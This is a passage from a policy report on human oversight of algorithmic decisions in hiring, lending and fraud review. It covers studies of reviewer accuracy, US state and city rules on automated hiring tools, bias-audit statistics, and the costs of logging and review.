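A study of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled over 27 months. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check the list and then search for more people, or skip it and only search. They contacted about 23 candidates per vacancy. The search results hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

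The researchers divided women's chances of being contacted by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. A ratio of 0.7 means that if recruiters contact 10% of the men with a CV online, they contact 7% of the women.

| Candidates | Women's chances relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations | 0.699 |
| Contacted after the recruiter skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted after the recruiter checked the list, in total | 0.854 |
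| – of these, candidates from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – of these, candidates from the recruiter's own search | 0.876 |

The combined process had the most equal result, but recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. Those choices could explain much of the combined process's advantage over purely human searches. The AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, so the ratio must have been roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. The AI's own lists were therefore about 0.03 more equal for the checked vacancies before any recruiter acted, while the final difference between the combined and human results was 0.04.

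The comparison within the checked vacancies is more convincing. For the same jobs, the ratio rose from 0.710 among the AI's top recommendations to 0.791 among the people recruiters contacted from its list. It also rose at each step from the candidates whose CVs recruiters saw, to those whose CVs they opened, to those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention leads to fairer choices. They think workload is a plausible reason the ratios varied from month to month, since Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time per vacancy in busy periods. The study did not test the workload explanation directly.

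Jobindex's recruiters may have some advantages over the participants in both experiments. They do this work every day, and some of the candidates they contact tell them whether the job was suitable. They can also look beyond the AI's list, whereas the participants could only choose among the people they were shown. A bank could similarly let its loan officers request documents that the model never used.

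Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the gender ratio, so replacing or retraining a few of them would probably achieve little. Improving the search software and the instructions, which they all share, is more promising.

The study measures gender balance, not whether recruiters found the best candidates. Its main comparison is with everyone who had a CV online, including people unqualified for the job, so a ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination. Jobindex doesn't learn who was hired, but candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the gender ratio was more equal, which suggests that the recruiters did not achieve balance by contacting unsuitable people. The results come from one company, which employs one of the two researchers.

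### Correcting the wrong cases

Reviewers who intervene at a sensible rate can still intervene in the wrong cases. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova asked 292 people to make predictions with the help of recommendations. Some participants could adjust the recommendations, while others had to accept them. Those who could adjust them were less likely to do so when the recommendations were least accurate, so the option to intervene made the final predictions worse.

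Explanations meant to help reviewers correct a system's mistakes can make them worse at it, as happened with the clinicians who chose antidepressants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Across several experiments with 3,800 participants, those who could see how a simple model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. A person who is busy following a calculation may not check whether its inputs make sense for the apartment.

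In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had participants answer questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. This result counts against buying explanations to help reviewers decide when to override a system.

Both experiments tested members of the public on fairly simple tasks. A loan officer who sees the same kind of explanation every day may learn to use it better. A vendor could test whether an explanation helps by planting errors and showing the explanation to only half of the officers. This would be better evidence than asking officers whether they like the explanation, which can't show that it helps.

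### Which cases to send to a person

If reviewers improve some decisions and worsen others, a firm could send them only the cases where they help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) presents a way to find those cases.

The method starts with the AI's probability x that a statement is true. The probability must be calibrated, which means that of all the statements the AI rates at 70%, about 70% really are true. An AI that decides alone chooses the likelier answer, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). At x = 0.9 or x = 0.1 it is right 90% of the time, and at x = 0.5 it is guessing. The researchers then measure V(x), the share of correct answers from people who have seen x. The rule is to automate a case if

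max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise to give it to a person. The firm doesn't need to know why people make mistakes, only how often they are right at each level of x.

Suppose a ride-hailing platform has 1,000 fraud flags, and its software estimates the probability that the driver committed fraud in each case. The platform tests its reviewers on old cases where it has since established whether the driver committed fraud.

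| Probability of fraud | Flags | Correct if software decides | Correct if a reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 270 (90%) | 255 (85%) |
| 60% | 300 | 180 (60%) | 225 (75%) |
| 95% | 400 | 380 (95%) | 352 (88%) |

The software alone would decide 830 flags correctly, and reviewers alone 832. If the software decides the flags at 10% and 95% and reviewers decide those at 60%, 875 decisions would be correct, with less than a third of the review work. To set thresholds for other probabilities, the platform can assume that reviewers' accuracy changes steadily between the tested levels. Under that assumption, the software and the reviewers are equally accurate at about 16% and 84%. The software would clear the driver below 16% and deactivate the account above 84%, and reviewers would handle everything in between.

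Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements, shown with a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model. Participants could search the internet and earned money for correct answers. They were right 62% of the time when the AI's probability was 50%, but did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, so the researchers used those figures as the thresholds. The researchers then used the results to predict the accuracy of several arrangements.

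| Arrangement | Predicted share correct |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |

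Having people check every statement barely improved on the AI alone. Checking took participants 47 seconds per statement, or about 585 hours in total, and produced roughly 90 more correct answers out of 45,000. Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better, and showing people the AI's probability for the statements they received made little difference. In September 2024 the researchers tested five of these arrangements, all except full automation, with new participants. The results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

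The participants' main problem was overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They gave the AI's probability about the right weight but relied too heavily on what they had found themselves. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%, although this had little effect on accuracy.

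Better models leave less for people to do. The researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement would send people a much smaller, though still substantial, share of the statements, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. This gives a firm that cares only about the number of correct answers a reason to save money by automating more each time it upgrades its model.

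Firms that decide about people usually have to consider the kinds of errors as well as their number. In the platform's top band, 380 of the 400 flagged drivers committed fraud, and the software would deactivate all 400, including the 20 who were innocent. The reviewers' 48 errors might consist of deactivating eight innocent drivers and clearing 40 fraudsters. If the platform considers a wrongful deactivation five times as bad as a missed fraud, the software's errors count as 100 and the reviewers' as 80, so the reviewers should decide these cases even though they are wrong more often. The method can include such weights, but someone has to choose them.

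The law may also rule out the most accurate division, as the EU's Platform Work Directive does for deactivations. A firm in this position can still use the method to allocate reviewers' time, for example by giving them two minutes for a flag at 98% and half an hour for one at 60%.

A bank would find V(x) harder to measure than the fact-checking researchers did, because they already knew which statements were true, while a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Figures from approved loans alone would not show the mistake that matters most to applicants, which is refusing someone who would have repaid. The bank could, at some cost, lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and see who defaults. It would also have to measure its own officers' accuracy, since the thresholds of 33% and 69% apply to members of the public checking facts with a 2024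 model.

Probabilities that are right on average can also be badly wrong for a small group. Suppose the 20 innocent drivers in the top band all use a phone model that misreports its location, and 25 of the band's 400 drivers have that phone. The software is right for 95% of the band but wrong for 80% of the drivers with that phone. Because its probabilities for them are so high, the rule would never send them to a reviewer. The platform can find the fault by also having people check a random sample of the automated cases. A 10% sample would include about two of the innocent drivers. Reviewers who recognise 60% of such cases would clear about one, so it could take several rounds before anyone noticed that the cleared drivers all had the same phone.

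## New York City and California: rules that depend on how much a human decides

In New York City and California, a recruiter's statement that a person made the hiring decision can determine whether special rules apply to the employer's AI software. Recruiters can say this whether they copy the AI's recommendations or improve on them. Colorado's new law also depends on how much the software contributed, but sets a lower threshold.

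### Which hiring tools New York City covers

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law prohibits employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Such tools use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for jobs or promotions. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), employers must publish a summary of the audit on their website before using the tool, and penalties start at $500 for a first violation. Employers must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and tell them which characteristics the tool will assess.

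For sex and for race or ethnicity, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although the figure could help a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination.

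The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" a person's decision, according to the vendor blog *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Under the city's 2023 rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment. An employer that treats the score as one consideration among several can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. Employers decide this themselves, with what *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered discretion".

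A criterion's weight is a poor guide to how much it affects a hiring decision. Suppose an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 30%, and the interview and work experience 35% each. If almost everyone gets between 70 and 80 points for both the interview and experience, each of these can change a candidate's total by at most 3.5 points. If the tool's scores run from 10 to 95, they can change the total by 25.5 points. The tool's scores then largely determine who gets the job, but the employer can still argue that the law doesn't apply because the tool has the lowest weight.

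### Few published audits

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for audits and notices. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided its tool is outside the law, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance".

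Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may really treat groups that evenly, but an employer whose tool did badly has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it and leave the audit unpublished.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one potential breach, and the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 more, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

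The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants were then often unaware that software had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. Better complaint handling will do little for applicants who never learn about the tool, so protecting them depends largely on whether the department looks for breaches itself.

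### How a pooled audit can hide discrimination

A published audit can also mislead. The city's rules let a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and the official example of the calculation appears to combine all of it. If a tool screens people for both a warehouse job and a finance job, the combined figures could hide a disparity between groups in one of them.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
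|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.63 for group A |
| Finance job | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 for group B |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled audit shows perfect equality, yet each job fails the four-fifths test, one to the disadvantage of group A and the other of group B. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The usual test divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error. For either job, with an average rate p of 0.65 or 0.35, this gives

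z = 0.30 / √(p(1 − p) × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.30 / 0.067, or about 4.4

Any value above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. The tool's bias toward group B in warehouse hiring does not help a group B applicant for a finance job.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that pooling hid such differences in practice. Their Stanford-led study covers almost 4.2 million applications screened by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022, from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and a model compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role. The model recommended an average of 58.2% of applicants per position. The researchers think employers were very likely to reject the others without considering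 them further.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. The researchers then tested each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. Testing hundreds of positions at once produces some false alarms, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold, which left 82 positions, or 10.6%. These positions attracted about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the same analysis flagged 5.3% of positions, which attracted 15% of their applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, about 40,800 more applications would have passed the screening.

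*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the 26% as a share of Black applicants. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications from Black applicants, and the share of applicants is 31%.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the study probably misses some affected positions. It also doesn't measure how well applicants would have done the job. A low impact ratio can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Testing each position separately also has a drawback, because with only 30 applicants, even a large gap can be due to chance. An auditor could report large positions separately and pool small ones only with similar jobs, which would avoid most of the problem in the table.

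The study also found that some people were not recommended for any position they applied to, a pattern that no single employer could see. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions screened by pymetrics and 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates are higher than they would be if the models judged applicants independently. The vendor reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect applications to several employers. In a simulation with 939 applicants, every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of 495 models. But an applicant would have had to try 25 positions to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

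A careful recruiter at one of these employers might advance an applicant whom the model had underrated, but would not know that three other firms had rejected the same person based on the same games.

### California's test for a human decision

The California Privacy Protection Agency completed its regulations on automated decisions in September 2025. Firms that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules apply only to firms covered by the state's privacy law, which are those that meet any one of three thresholds: annual revenue of roughly $28 million, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue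 from selling or sharing personal information (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

The regulations define automated decision-making technology as technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the firm uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. According to the text quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, examines it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently based on that analysis.

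A reviewer who fails any of these conditions doesn't count. A loan officer who can override a score but doesn't know what it measures fails the first. One who understands the score but looks at nothing else in the file fails the second, and one who needs a manager's permission to override it probably fails the third. The test has no explicit time requirement, although a reviewer with too little time couldn't do the analysis. Unlike the British draft guidance, it also doesn't emphasize keeping a record of what the reviewer did.

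If the reviewer passes, the firm avoids several duties:

- It need not give people a notice before using the technology, explaining how the system works, what a person's role is and what happens to those who opt out.
- It need not offer an opt-out or, as an alternative, an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.
- It need not answer requests for the system's output and an account of how the firm used it.
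- It need not carry out the risk assessment that the regulations require for such technology, although other uses of personal data may still call for one.

Employers already do not have to offer the opt-out for hiring tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do the job, provided the tools work and do not discriminate unlawfully. For these employers, the main advantage of involving a person is that they do not have to give the notice or answer requests for information. The National Law Review says that enough human involvement lets firms avoid "burdensome compliance activities". Discrimination law and the state's general privacy rights still apply.

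The same software can fall under the regulations for some applicants but not others. Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications, its software rejects 1,500, and a recruiter studies the other 500 with full authority to choose among them. The rejections are automated decisions, but the recruiter's choices are not. If the recruiter also spends an hour scrolling through the rejections, at 2.4 seconds each, the employer may be tempted to say that a person reviewed all 2,000 applications.

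California's earlier draft would have covered more of these cases because it included technology that substantially facilitates a person's decision. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism. Its chair, Jennifer Urban, expects the regulations to change as the agency learns more, according to Baker McKenzie.

### Colorado's lower threshold

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. It would have imposed a duty of care and required risk management programmes and impact assessments. xAI sued to stop it, and the state's attorney general agreed in April 2026 to suspend enforcement, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The legislature replaced the law a month later, and the new one takes effect on 1 January 2027.

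The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about matters such as a job, a loan, housing or insurance. The technology's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect its outcome. Software that ranks applicants for a recruiter can meet this test even if the recruiter makes the final choice. Unlike California's regulations, the law has no exemption based on a firm's size.

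Firms must tell people that they use such technology, which they can do with a prominent public notice. After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The affected person can then have wrong data corrected and request a meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision and have enough information about the system's output. They must also consider the primary evidence and not default to the output. California's definition has no equivalent of the rule against defaulting to the output. Firms must keep records for at least three years after each decision. The law gives individuals no right to sue.

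Human judgment therefore matters in two ways in Colorado. It can exempt a decision from the law if the system's output played almost no part, and human review is a remedy for people affected by decisions the law still covers. Under the August draft rules, the reviewer would have to be independent where feasible and could not use automated decision-making technology to help with the review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

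The dispute over the rules has centred on how to tell whether an output influenced a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards. Under the first, an output counts as an influence unless its effect was trivial. Under the second, the law may not cover an output if other, independent information played a significantly larger role.

Both standards presume influence if the output was about the person, the decision-maker saw it or used it for screening, and the decision was consistent with it. They differ in how a firm can rebut this presumption. Under the first standard, for example, a firm can show that the recruiter recorded a judgment before seeing the output. Under the second, it can show that the recruiter had authority and knowledge of the subject, and reviewed substantial other information that supported the decision. This second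 kind of evidence is weaker because it shows that the recruiter could have decided without the tool, but not that the recruiter did so.

The October draft adopts the second standard but keeps the presumption. Crenshaw (2026) welcomes that standard on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. But he argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and removes the incentive to have people review decisions.

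He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. If a tool and a recruiter each make the correct yes-or-no choice 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if the recruiter never sees the tool's output. His point about incentives is less convincing. The draft accepts evidence of independent review and other evidence from the time of the decision, so a firm whose recruiters examine the files can rebut the presumption by recording what they did. The firm has that evidence and the rejected applicant doesn't, which is a good reason to place the burden on the firm.

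Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the October hearing, while business groups wanted more time to comply (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The attorney general must adopt the final rules by 1 January.

### What firms gain from real review, and from claiming it

Positions in the pymetrics study received an average of 2,404 applications. The models did not recommend about 42% of applicants, or roughly 1,000 per position. Reviewing these would take a recruiter about 33 hours at two minutes each, or about 33 minutes at two seconds each. In either case, the employer could make the same statement about human involvement if the recruiter is trained and has the authority to change the result.

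California's rules should exempt only the first employer, because nobody can review and analyse an application in two seconds. But each employer decides for itself whether it qualifies, and one that claims the exemption sends no notice under these rules, so applicants may not know there was any software to ask about. The Comptroller found the same problem in New York.

Such an exemption makes sense because an opt-out lets a person ask for a human decision, which adds little if a competent person already makes one. Broad definitions can also impose paperwork on firms that barely use a score. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, warned that Colorado's low threshold could disrupt routine business operations and recommended a narrower standard like California's. An exemption also gives firms a reason to pay for proper review. Such review can be worthwhile, as at Jobindex, where recruiters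 contacted a more balanced group of candidates than the software recommended.

However, even sincere review may leave the tool's bias in place. Participants in the University of Washington's experiment closely followed a moderately biased AI. Recruiters who did the same could well meet California's conditions if they also understood the tool. Their employer would then not have to notify applicants, even though the software had influenced the choice about as much as if it had decided alone.

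The exemption is hardest to defend for New York's bias audit. An audit measures the tool's recommendations, which are equally biased whether a recruiter follows them, ignores them or gives them a weight of 30%. Human discretion affects how much harm the bias does, but an employer can't know how much discretion it needs until the bias has been measured. A better rule would require audits and notices for every tool that scores or ranks people, and let human involvement exempt firms only from the duty to offer a human decision. Small employers would have more work, though a vendor could commission one audit and report the results separately for each type of job.

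New York could make its present law easier to enforce with a much smaller change. It could require employers that use a scoring tool but consider it exempt to say so publicly and give a one-sentence reason, such as "interviews count for more than the score". Researchers and the city could then tell employers that have exempted themselves from those that say nothing. Wright and colleagues could not make this distinction among the 373 employers in their study that had posted no audit.

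## What review and logs cost, and how vendors price them

A firm that says a person reviewed its decisions needs logs to prove it, and vendors often include detailed logs only in their more expensive plans. Logs usually cost far less than reviewers' time, but a firm that didn't pay for them in advance can't get them once a dispute begins, as some Microsoft customers discovered in 2023.

### The log that Microsoft sold as an extra

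In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email in the Microsoft accounts of 22 organisations, including the US State Department and Commerce Department. According to the official investigation, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the State Department noticed first because it had bought a premium licence that logged every access to a mailbox, and its analysts had written a rule that alerted them to unusual entries. Few, if any, of the other victims had that licence.

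Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that intruders had taken data two days earlier, and switched on the premium log. Microsoft couldn't supply earlier entries for that log because it had never collected them. Other records it provided later dated the first access to 6 June, but the department had too little data to assess the damage fully. British victims also lacked the premium log, which made it harder for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to check Microsoft's account of the earlier activity.

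The Cyber Safety Review Board said that buying the log would not have been enough. The State Department's analysts had three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access, and few organisations examined this log in detail. The board still concluded that cloud companies should stop selling detailed security logs as part of a paid package. It recommended that they record all access to customers' business data and keep the logs for at least six months at no extra charge.

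By then Microsoft had announced that customers with standard licences would get 30 more logs free, including the one that exposed the intrusion. From October 2023 it also extended their default retention period from 90 to 180 days. Premium customers still got a year, with an option to extend it to ten. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, federal agencies received the additional logs in early 2024, regardless of their licence. CISA advises all technology providers to supply good audit logs at no extra charge.

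That advice is about detecting intruders, and a list of who opened a mailbox won't show why a loan officer rejected an applicant. But a bank that buys better logging only after a complaint arrives has the same problem as the Commerce Department, because the new logs won't cover the disputed decision.

### Which business AI plans include logs

When a loan officer asks a general-purpose assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude to assess an application, the bank's subscription determines what record it will have of the exchange. Both companies reserve their main compliance records for their Enterprise plans.

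According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, only Enterprise and education customers can use its Compliance Platform, which exports conversations and other activity to a customer's own legal or security software. In December 2025 OpenAI added log files that can't be altered and a log of administrators' actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* lists usage visibility and administrative controls for the cheaper Business plan, and points to Enterprise for firms that want more advanced controls.

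Anthropic divides its plans similarly. *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists audit logs, control over how long data is kept, and a compliance interface that gives access to chat histories. *What is the Team plan?* lists none of these. Anthropic's description of the Enterprise plan gives no seat price, but the software vendor Runbear reports $20 a seat per month plus usage.

| Plan | Price per user per month, billed annually | Records | Date |
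|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | $20 | No access to the Compliance Platform | 28 October 2026 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not public; buyers contact the sales team | Compliance logs, kept for 30 days unless the customer downloads them | 22 November 2026 |
| Claude Team | $20 | No audit logs listed | 19 November 2026 |
| Claude Enterprise | $20 plus all usage, according to Runbear (November 2026) | Audit logs, compliance interface, adjustable retention | 8 September 2026 |

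Claude's Team and Enterprise plans have the same seat price, so a buyer can't tell from it what the logs cost. Team requires at least two seats and includes a usage allowance, while Enterprise requires at least 20 seats, or 50 through the sales team, and includes no usage. A bank with five loan officers would pay $1,200 a year for Team. To get the logs, it would have to buy 15 seats it doesn't need and pay at least $4,800 a year for Enterprise, plus usage. The minimum wouldn't affect a bank with 500 officers.

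None of these plans lists an approval step, in which a person must accept an output before it takes effect. A bank that wants one would have to build it or buy other software. Vendors of specialised products for lending, hiring or insurance claims may also charge quite differently.

### What Microsoft's logs contain, and what they cost

Microsoft now includes logs of its own Copilot assistants in its standard audit service. The fields Microsoft describes cover the user, the time, the files the assistant opened, and the model's name and version. These would fill several rows of the declined loan's record. They don't include the threshold, the officer's decision or the reasons for it, so the bank would have to record those itself.

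Default retention periods can also be too short. Microsoft keeps these logs for 180 days by default, and *Control 3.1*, an unofficial guide, warns that this applies to Copilot records even under premium licences unless the customer sets a longer period. The AI Act requires at least six months, which is 181 to 184 days. A bank that relied on Microsoft's default for a high-risk system would delete its logs one to four days too early. With OpenAI's 30-day period, it would delete them about five months too early.

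Microsoft charges by volume to keep records of other companies' AI products. On 1 December 2026 it listed $15 per million audit records, $6 a month per million stored messages, and $20 a month per gigabyte for material prepared for legal disputes. Suppose the example bank uses another company's AI agent, which receives twelve prompts and gives twelve answers on each of 250,000 loan applications a year. If each prompt and its answer produce one audit record, the audit log costs $45 a year. If the bank keeps the messages for three years, it will eventually store 18 million prompts and answers, for $108 a month. The log and storage together then cost about half a cent per application.

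Monitoring the content is more expensive. Microsoft previously listed software that scans messages for problems at $300 or $500 per million text records, depending on the type of check. At those prices, scanning the bank's six million messages a year would cost at least $1,800. Messages longer than 1,000 characters would cost more, because Microsoft counts each further 1,000 characters as another record. The analyst Miller (2026) considers these metered costs hard to manage and says they require dedicated effort. An employee who spends two days a month managing them may cost the bank more than the logs do.

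At these prices, usage charges would deter few banks from logging. The greater risk is that nobody turns logging on. Microsoft leaves logs of other companies' AI products off by default, and the customer has to enable usage-based billing before turning them on.

### Official estimates of the cost of compliance

According to DataGuidance, a 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that complying with the proposed AI Act would cost a total of about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment in it. The estimate covered human oversight, record-keeping, training data, information for users, accuracy and robustness.

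Critics then applied the study's figures to all spending on AI. The think tank CEPS (2021), which had worked on the study, replied that the main costs would fall only on high-risk systems, which it had assumed to be 10% of the total. The critics had also left out an adjustment for what firms would do anyway, which matters for banks because they kept credit files and employed loan officers long before the AI Act.

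The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* contains lower figures for each AI system:

| Cost to businesses | One-off | Recurring |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | €5,000–8,000 |
| Verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 | – |

A recurring cost of €8,000 would not pay for much human review, even if the firm spent all of it on reviewers. If a loan officer costs the bank €36 an hour, including overheads, €8,000 pays for about 222 hours, or less than six working weeks for one person. The example bank's five officers work about 10,000 hours a year, at a cost of €360,000. Most of that is not a cost of the AI Act, since the bank would need people for difficult applications anyway. But the Commission's estimate would be far too low for a bank that had planned to automate these decisions completely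 and now has to keep the officers.

One-off costs can exceed the estimate too. They include the screens and override functions the vendor builds, the first round of training, and any test of the reviewers before launch. The test with fifty planted errors would take 400 hours and cost €14,400 at the same wage, about twice the Commission's one-off estimate for meeting all the requirements. If the bank repeats the test after every major update, it becomes a recurring cost.

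Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms. A recurring cost of €8,000 a year comes to €8 per decision for a lender that makes 1,000 decisions a year, but only about three cents for one that makes 250,000. By contrast, the staff time for a five-minute review costs €3 at either lender. A report for the UK government criticised the 2021 study for calculating only the total cost of compliance and leaving out any disproportionate effect on small firms, the costs that firms pass on to consumers, and changes in consumers' trust.

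### When a review pays for itself

A buyer deciding whether to pay for human review can compare the mistakes that reviewers correct with those they introduce and with the cost of their time:

Net benefit per reviewed case = pqL − (1 − p)rM − c

Here p is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, q is the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong output, and r is the chance that a reviewer makes a correct output wrong. L is the firm's loss when a wrong output is left uncorrected, M is its loss when a reviewer makes a correct output wrong, and c is the cost of the review.

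Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, reviewers introduce errors into 1% of the correct ones, each wrong output that remains after review costs €500, and a review takes five minutes and costs €3. Whether review saves money then depends on how many of the wrong outputs reviewers correct.

| Share of wrong outputs corrected | Losses avoided | New losses | Reviewer's time | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
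| 40% | €10.00 | €4.75 | €3.00 | €2.25 |
| 20% | €5.00 | €4.75 | €3.00 | −€2.75 |

The firm breaks even on review when reviewers correct 31% of wrong outputs. Below 19%, review would lose money even if the reviewers worked for free, because the mistakes they introduced would cost more than their corrections saved.

The mistakes reviewers introduce have a large effect because reviewers see 19 right outputs for every wrong one. If they spoil 2% of the right outputs instead of 1%, they have to correct another 19% of the wrong ones to make up for it. At a correction rate of 40%, that increase would turn the benefit of €2.25 into a loss of €2.50. Training reviewers to be more suspicious of the system could easily cause it.

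The buyer rarely knows q or r and cannot safely adopt a rate from the experiments in lending and hiring. Its own test may also be inconclusive. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could be below the break-even point of 31%. Reducing the margin to nine points would take about 115 planted errors.

Review costs vary greatly between industries. If a medical review costs $200, error rates stay the same, and reviewers correct 40% of wrong outputs, review breaks even only if each mistake costs the insurer about $19,000. Very few insurers would review a $350 blood test at that threshold.

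The bank can gain considerably more by reviewing only the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications a day and its software can pick out 100 in which 20% of the outputs are wrong, leaving an error rate of about 3.3% in the other 900. With a five-minute review and a correction rate of 40%, each review in the first group gains €33, while each review in the second loses about €1.17. Reviewing only the 100 gains the bank €3,300 a day and takes little more than one officer, compared with €2,250 and more than ten officers for reviewing all 1,000.

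The bank could use some of the time it saves to review these 100 files more carefully. A 24-minute review costs €14.40 instead of €3. The longer review is worth the added cost if it raises the correction rate from 40% to more than about 51%, which is most plausible if the officer uses the extra time to call the applicant.

Review also has up-front costs. If the bank spends €14,400 on testing its reviewers and gains €2.25 per review, it needs 6,400 reviews to recover the money. At 50 reviews a day, the bank would recover it in about half a year. A small employer that reviews 200 job applications a year would need 32 years, assuming the same up-front cost and gain per review.

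### Losses the buyer doesn't bear

L and M include only the buyer's losses. In the loan example, a default costs the bank €9,000 and a wrongful refusal €900, so a bank that counts only its own money will value catching a bad loan ten times as highly as catching a wrongful refusal. The calculation leaves out the refused applicant's losses.

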